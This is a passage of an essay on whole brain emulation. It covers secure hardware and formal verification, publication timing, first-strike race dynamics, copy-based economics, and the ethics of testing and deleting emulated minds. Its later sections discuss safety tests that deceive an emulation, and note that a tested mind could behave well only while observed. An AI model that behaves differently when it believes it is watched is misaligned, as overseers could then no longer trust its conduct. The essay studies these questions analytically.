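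The scheme also doesn't address the theft of CPU cycles. It removes much of the motive for kidnapping, because a kidnapper gains little from a person who can't be read, altered or replayed. But intruders who want the machine can still delete the person running on it and use the machine themselves. In the comments under *Secure homes for digital people*, one reader points out that backups might not help, because the protection against replays also blocks a restored copy. Bringing the person up to date would require a record of every input since the backup. Another comment describes the scheme as "a fun cryptography problem" and not serious business, and a third calls keeping physical control of one's own hardware "plan A".

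### What changed in 2026

AI has since strengthened both attackers and defenders. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in software, and that the standard defences are no longer sufficient. It proposes formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property for every permitted input, instead of testing a sample. This used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. With the company Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

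The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), but nobody has to read them. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explained that AI suits this work because a small, verified program rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense. He expected cheaper proofs to let people verify much more software.

The libraries in the same project came from Google's OSS-Fuzz, which looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude still found bugs that had gone undetected for years. An attacker with a similar model could look for such bugs too, and one unpatched bug may be enough to break into a system.

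The guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. The proofs show that the test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Attackers commonly exploit memory errors to seize computers, so the proofs are relevant to the theft of CPU cycles. But a thief could use a stolen password, bribe an employee or exploit a flaw in the chip. The proofs don't address Eckersley's concerns about hardware, and a cluster running emulations would need security across thousands of chips and the network between them.

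This evidence bears more directly on Christiano's scheme. He worried that an attacker could try trillions of malicious inputs until one broke the home's software. A proof that covers every input is the right kind of defence against that, and a simple home would be manageable to verify.

However, no software proof would stop an attacker from talking a person into a mistake. Someone who stole an unprotected copy of an emulated security guard could rehearse on the copy until an approach worked, then use that approach on the original. Tests of ordinary software can't measure that risk. The 2026 results make it harder to argue that software flaws are unavoidable, but attackers could still get in through the hardware or the people.

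### Whether to publish before security is settled

Someone could agree that openness is safer on secure computers, and expect computers to become secure, yet still not want to publish everything now. Publication can't be undone. Let p be the probability that computers are secure when emulation arrives. Let L be the extra harm from having published if they are not, and D the benefit lost by publishing late if they are. Publishing now is better than waiting to find out only if:

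pD > (1 − p)L

If p is 80 percent, D must still be more than a quarter of L to justify not waiting. If L is a catastrophe and D is a few years of slower research with less outside scrutiny, waiting is the better choice even when security is likely.

Waiting has problems that this inequality leaves out. A laboratory that gains a lead in secret has a reason to keep it, and may refuse to publish even once publishing is safe. Outsiders will have had no chance to find the flaws in its code. It is also hard to know when to stop waiting, because a system with an undiscovered flaw looks just like a secure one.

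But researchers can make the decision in stages. A simulated worm or fly is useless to someone who steals computing time, so publishing its code adds almost nothing to L and lets other people check the work. L rises sharply with the first working emulation of a mammal, because much of the same code might run a human scan. Researchers could reasonably publish up to that point, then hold back the remaining pieces until data-centre owners had shown, under serious attack, that they could keep control of their machines. The separate worry in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, that partial emulations would help AI developers, applies before the first mammal emulation.

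## Races, economic disruption and the treatment of emulated minds

Secure computers would keep thieves from seizing an emulation's computing time, but governments could still fight over the technology, employers could replace their staff with copies, and whoever owns the machines could mistreat the minds running on them.

### How a race could turn into a war

In their abstract, Eckersley and Sandberg mention geopolitics only in connection with stolen CPU cycles. According to later summaries, the full paper raises wider concerns, including emulations that run too fast for human leaders to negotiate and defensive measures that rivals mistake for attacks. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy in May 2015 that some emulations might have reason to fear others, which would give them an incentive to attack first, and that the fighting could escalate in unexpected ways.

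A first-strike advantage exists when the side that attacks first gains enough to make waiting dangerous. Let P be the value a state puts on continued peace, A the value of attacking first, S the value of the outcome if its rival attacks first, and q the probability that the rival will attack. Attacking looks better than waiting if

A > (1 − q)P + qS, or equivalently q > (P − A) / (P − S)

Suppose P is 100, A is 80 and S is 0. This state prefers peace, but it will attack if it thinks the chance of a rival's attack is above 20 percent. If A rises to 95, that threshold falls to 5 percent. The rival makes the same calculation, so each side's fear of being attacked increases the other's.

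A race to build emulations lowers P, because peace is worth less to a state that expects a rival to overtake it for good. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that in a race to superintelligence, a state may see an adversary's coming military advantage as a threat to its existence, and could respond with conventional weapons or a cyberattack. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), even unfounded worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. Both works are about AI, but the mechanism only requires each side to believe that the winner will gain a decisive lead.

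Copies that are willing to die raise A. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first. Retaliation would still kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants, which is a disaster if they care about their own survival. One power, however, is a "superorganism", Shulman's name for a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Its members already delete and replace each other every day, so for them losing 90 percent is only a temporary shortage of hardware.

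How long the loss lasts depends on how fast industry can rebuild. Growing back from 10 percent takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). Shulman cites economic models in which an emulation economy might double every few weeks or less. At two weeks per doubling, the attacker would recover in about seven weeks. If hardware capacity doubled only every two years, recovery would take six to seven years, and any third power could take advantage in the meantime. So self-sacrifice makes a first strike much more attractive if factories can also rebuild very quickly.

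Speed raises q because it leaves less time to find out what the other side is doing. If a government needs eight hours to gather its leaders and decide, a rival's emulated planners get 40 hours at five times human speed, and about eleven months at a thousand times. The government could keep pace by handing the decision to its own emulations, but that would remove the delay that gives people a chance to reconsider. Defensive steps add to the problem because, from the outside, they can look just like preparation for an attack. For example, a state worried about theft might make a thousand copies of its best security expert to look for weaknesses in foreign systems.

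### What could prevent it

Slow hardware helps at several of these points. It keeps emulations near human speed, delays recovery after a war and makes a sudden lead less likely. It also makes a treaty easier to enforce, because inspectors only need to watch large data centres.

Retaliation is a more familiar safeguard. *The Manhattan Trap* describes an arms-control effort that tried to remove the incentive for a nuclear first strike by prioritizing "highly survivable systems", weapons that an enemy could not reliably destroy. For emulations, the equivalent might be backups and spare hardware in many protected places. These would raise S, since the victim of an attack could recover, and lower A, since the victim could hit back. But losses that would deter a human government might not deter a superorganism. Threatening its factories or its last saved copies would probably work better than threatening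 its members.

There are also reasons to doubt that the race would lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and says it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something ostensibly harmless. Spying might also make any lead short-lived. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's lead growing explosively.

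Shulman thinks copying emulations could help enforce a treaty as well as fight a war. Two distrustful states could set up joint inspection teams, with each side contributing copies of an emulation it trusts. The teams would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and all parties could inspect what the teams see. Each member could raise the alarm independently, but only in short public messages, which would make it hard to smuggle out secrets. Regularly restoring the inspectors to an earlier saved state would erase whatever else they had learned, so a country could admit them without revealing the details of its defences.

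This scheme is clever, but it needs computers that neither state can secretly break into. If attackers can always get in, each side has to assume that the other has corrupted the inspectors. The scheme also has to exist before the crisis, and states in a race have little time to design it. A simpler early agreement on where large clusters are and who may inspect them looks more realistic, though it would not reveal what the chips were running.

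Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) gave a more optimistic forecast, looking ahead to 2063, in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, which appeared in the same journal issue as "Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" They built four scenarios from two main uncertainties: whether engineers can develop tiny probes that collect data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation becomes cooperative or competitive. They judged the most likely scenario to be one in which emulation succeeds and people use it for "moderately cooperative ends".

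That forecast is compatible with the path to war. A world that is moderately cooperative on the whole can still contain two governments that terrify each other. The forecast is also a judgement about which of four scenarios is most likely, so the other three remain possible. Eth and his co-authors give a reason not to treat war as the default, but their forecast is weak evidence that governments can skip the precautions.

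### Turning money into loyal workers

In his interview, Eckersley explained why copying would change who has power. At present, a billionaire who is a bad leader will probably build a bad organisation, while someone with modest means and a talent for management can sometimes build a powerful one, because building an organisation requires persuading and supervising other people. An emulation could spend its money on copies of itself instead, so Eckersley thought its capacity could grow in step with its resources.

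Suppose an ordinary organisation's output is proportional to its resources raised to the power of 0.8, because coordination gets harder as it expands. A thousandfold increase in resources then gives it about 250 times the output. An organisation of copies that avoided this loss would produce four times as much from the same resources. The advantage would be smaller in work that depends on variety, since a thousand copies of one engineer may all miss the same flaw. Copies also become less alike as they have different experiences.

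Shulman's superorganisms deal with drift by deleting copies before they change much, and their willingness to do this also makes them more productive. An employer could save an emulation when it is most rested and alert, make a copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An employer could also try different ways of training thousands or millions of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that care about their own survival would try to escape this arrangement.

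Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. The copy in this case is the person's only successor, which differs from dying while a copy made the night before carries on. Still, the survey suggests that some people might accept that too, and a few would be enough because they could be copied.

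The economist Robin Hanson describes a less extreme society of emulations, or "ems", in *The Age of Em* (2016). According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects people to upload only a few hundred brains, perhaps a thousand, mostly those of the world's most productive people. Their copies form competing clans, possibly with billions or trillions of members each. The emulations still care what happens to them as individuals, and most fear mind theft because a thief could torture or enslave the stolen copy. Shulman's reasoning suggests that such clans would face pressure from rivals whose members don't mind being deleted.

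The pressure comes through wages. As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs, making another is profitable. Copies multiply until wages fall to the cost of running them, and then a lineage with a modest advantage can outbid the others for hardware. Suppose one lineage starts as 1 percent of the population and grows 5 percent faster than the rest in each round of copying. It becomes the majority after 95 rounds, which is under two years if a round takes a week.

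Eckersley feared the traits that selection among emulations would favour. Selection for efficiency could produce a world of "all work and no play", while selection for aggression would be more obviously dangerous. The lineage most eager to copy itself might also end up owning everything without violence. Any of these outcomes could occur even if the starting population were decent people.

It also matters who is emulated first. Eckersley's first worry about emulation was that people with dangerous personalities, such as sociopaths, could gain power through it. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) likewise argues for great care in choosing the first person, because the emulation will begin with that person's memories, temperament and values. The people who most want thousands of copies of themselves may be the worst choices. Employers might select for productivity and obedience, and even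 a kind person may behave differently when commanding a thousand bodies.

### When copying would become affordable

None of this happens while emulations cost far more than people. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, running one would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour in 2026. To compete with a worker on $50 an hour, the cost would have to fall by a factor of

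20,000 / 50 = 400 to 80,000 / 50 = 1,600

which is roughly nine to eleven halvings. At one halving every two years, that takes 18 to 22 years. If Shulman's trick of copying a worker at their best tripled output, it would save about three of those years.

But cheaper chips would also make other AI cheaper. On djbinder's figures, the hardware for one emulation could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If that hardware costs $40,000 an hour, each copy of the model costs $16 to $32 an hour. Once an emulation costs $50 an hour, each copy would cost two to four cents an hour. Employers would then want emulations only for work that AI still couldn't do, or for customers who insisted on a human mind. If general AI arrives first, the collapse in wages that Hanson and Shulman describe would probably have a cause other than emulation.

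A dictator might still pay $40,000 an hour for a perfectly loyal emulated deputy, and a billionaire might pay it to keep control of a company after death. Eckersley's argument about power is therefore stronger than the argument about ordinary jobs.

Governments could limit copying or ban routine deletion, but Shulman expects such rules to be costly. If one country allowed superorganisms and its economy doubled every few weeks, others would have to abandon their rules or fall behind. This competition would intensify the race between states and push developers to adopt edits that raise productivity, even edits that risk insanity or a change of values.

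### Suffering, consent and deletion

The conclusions in Eckersley and Sandberg's abstract concern danger to society, not how people should treat an emulation. Other work from the same month took up that subject. Muzyka (2014), in *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities*, considered the legal implications of granting personhood to artificial intelligences and emulated humans. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, which went online eleven days before the joint paper, covered the moral questions more broadly.

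Sandberg's central idea, which he calls the principle of assuming the most, is to treat an emulation as though it may have every mental property of the brain it copies (BioEdge, *Great suffering software!*). Under this principle, an emulated mouse should get the same consideration as a real mouse. Sandberg told Live Science that this might mean giving the mouse virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the simulation (*Uploading the Mind*).

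The principle would give an emulated mouse only the protection that a laboratory mouse gets, and laboratories routinely kill mice. But a laboratory could easily repeat a painful experiment on a million emulated mice, and rules written for live animals don't cover that. Leaving pain out of the emulation also has a drawback, because it changes the animal's behaviour and makes it harder to tell whether the emulation works.

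Sandberg hopes that researchers will learn more once they can ask a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain. The answer may not settle much. Hanson points out in his earlier essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that an emulation has to act as if it feels, because it has to act like the original. A successful emulation of someone who believes they are conscious will therefore say it is conscious, whichever theory of consciousness is right. Its answers might be more useful for finding faults in the emulation, such as a pain the original never had.

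Early emulations are likely to be faulty. Hanson expected most early models that were slightly inaccurate to go crazy or attempt suicide, for example because they got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong. Sandberg thinks people would have a duty to care for brain-damaged emulations, and that switching them off might be as wrong as killing a patient. At $40,000 an hour, running one such emulation would cost about $350 million a year. No laboratory could afford to run many, so laboratories would be strongly tempted to delete them.

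The risk that emulated minds will suffer is also a reason against scanning brains before anyone understands them, the approach Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour. Researchers who don't understand the brains they are running will make more faulty emulations and find it harder to tell which ones are suffering.

Researchers could pause a damaged emulation, store it and wake it once they knew how to repair it, an option that human patients lack. Sandberg regards it as unsettled whether this would be permissible. Storage seems much better than deletion or years of distress, provided that somebody has a binding obligation to return to the emulation. Sandberg also suggests that an emulation destroyed and then restored from a backup suffers only a "partial" death, since it loses just the memories made after the backup.

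Scanning will probably destroy the original brain, which Sandberg compares to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A volunteer can consent to that, but it is less clear that the volunteer can consent on behalf of a copy that wakes up and changes its mind, or of the thousandth copy made ten years later. The law would also have to decide which copy is bound by a contract, who owns the original's property and whether all copies are guilty of a crime committed before the copying.

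### Why making an emulation safe may wrong it

The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, use a thought experiment to show how badly engineers could treat an emulation by applying ordinary safety measures. A company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Once she can think coherently, engineers test whether her values are safe by tricking her into believing she has escaped and watching whether she copies herself or attacks anyone. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They also put her through simulated betrayal and bereavement to see whether her good behaviour lasts.

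Bradley and Saad identify ten possible wrongs in this story: creating Emma for such a purpose, destroying her earlier versions, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. The company would have to avoid or justify all ten, and show that it wasn't harming her in some way that humans can't imagine. Bradley and Saad don't think this is impossible, but they conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems.

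The company might reply that Emma's life is good overall and that she wouldn't exist without the testing. Bradley and Saad answer that giving someone pleasures doesn't generally cancel a wrong done to them, and that a later Emma's happiness can't compensate an earlier Emma whom the company deleted. The company also can't easily plead self-defence, since it created the danger.

Bradley and Saad's case is weaker for an emulation copied from a single volunteer. Emma starts as an incoherent average of many minds, so her makers have to shape her values. A faithful copy of one decent adult already has formed values, and the original can agree to some tests beforehand. But it would still be reckless to give the copy great power without checking how it copes with its new situation. Shulman recommends selecting and testing early emulations carefully. He describes establishing their loyalties through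 staged situations and direct observation of their software, which Bradley and Saad count as deception and surveillance.

Some compromises would keep part of the safety benefit:

| Safety measure | Danger it addresses | Possible wrong | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tests | Good behaviour only under observation | Deception and surveillance | The volunteer agrees to a limited period of unannounced tests, and the copy can withdraw |
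| Deleting copies | Values that drift over time | Killing a person | Pause and store copies, with a duty to wake them |
| Editing values | Hostile aims | Brainwashing | Choose volunteers carefully and limit each copy's power |
| Denying votes | Winning elections by making copies | Disenfranchisement | Copies of one person share a fixed number of votes |

Each compromise has a drawback. An emulation that knows it might be in a test could behave well until the testing ends, and one that can withdraw might do so just before failing. Making copies share one vote stops a rich candidate from manufacturing supporters, but a copy that has lived separately for 30 years could fairly object to having a thousandth of a vote.

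Limiting the number of copies creates less conflict between safety and the welfare of emulations. It slows selection, makes it harder for one person to build an army, and leaves fewer minds to mistreat if something goes wrong. Secure hardware protects outsiders from hijacked emulations and emulations from kidnappers, but it also hides a cruel owner's abuse. To be fair to emulations, a secure system would need to let them contact an independent inspector without their owner's permission.
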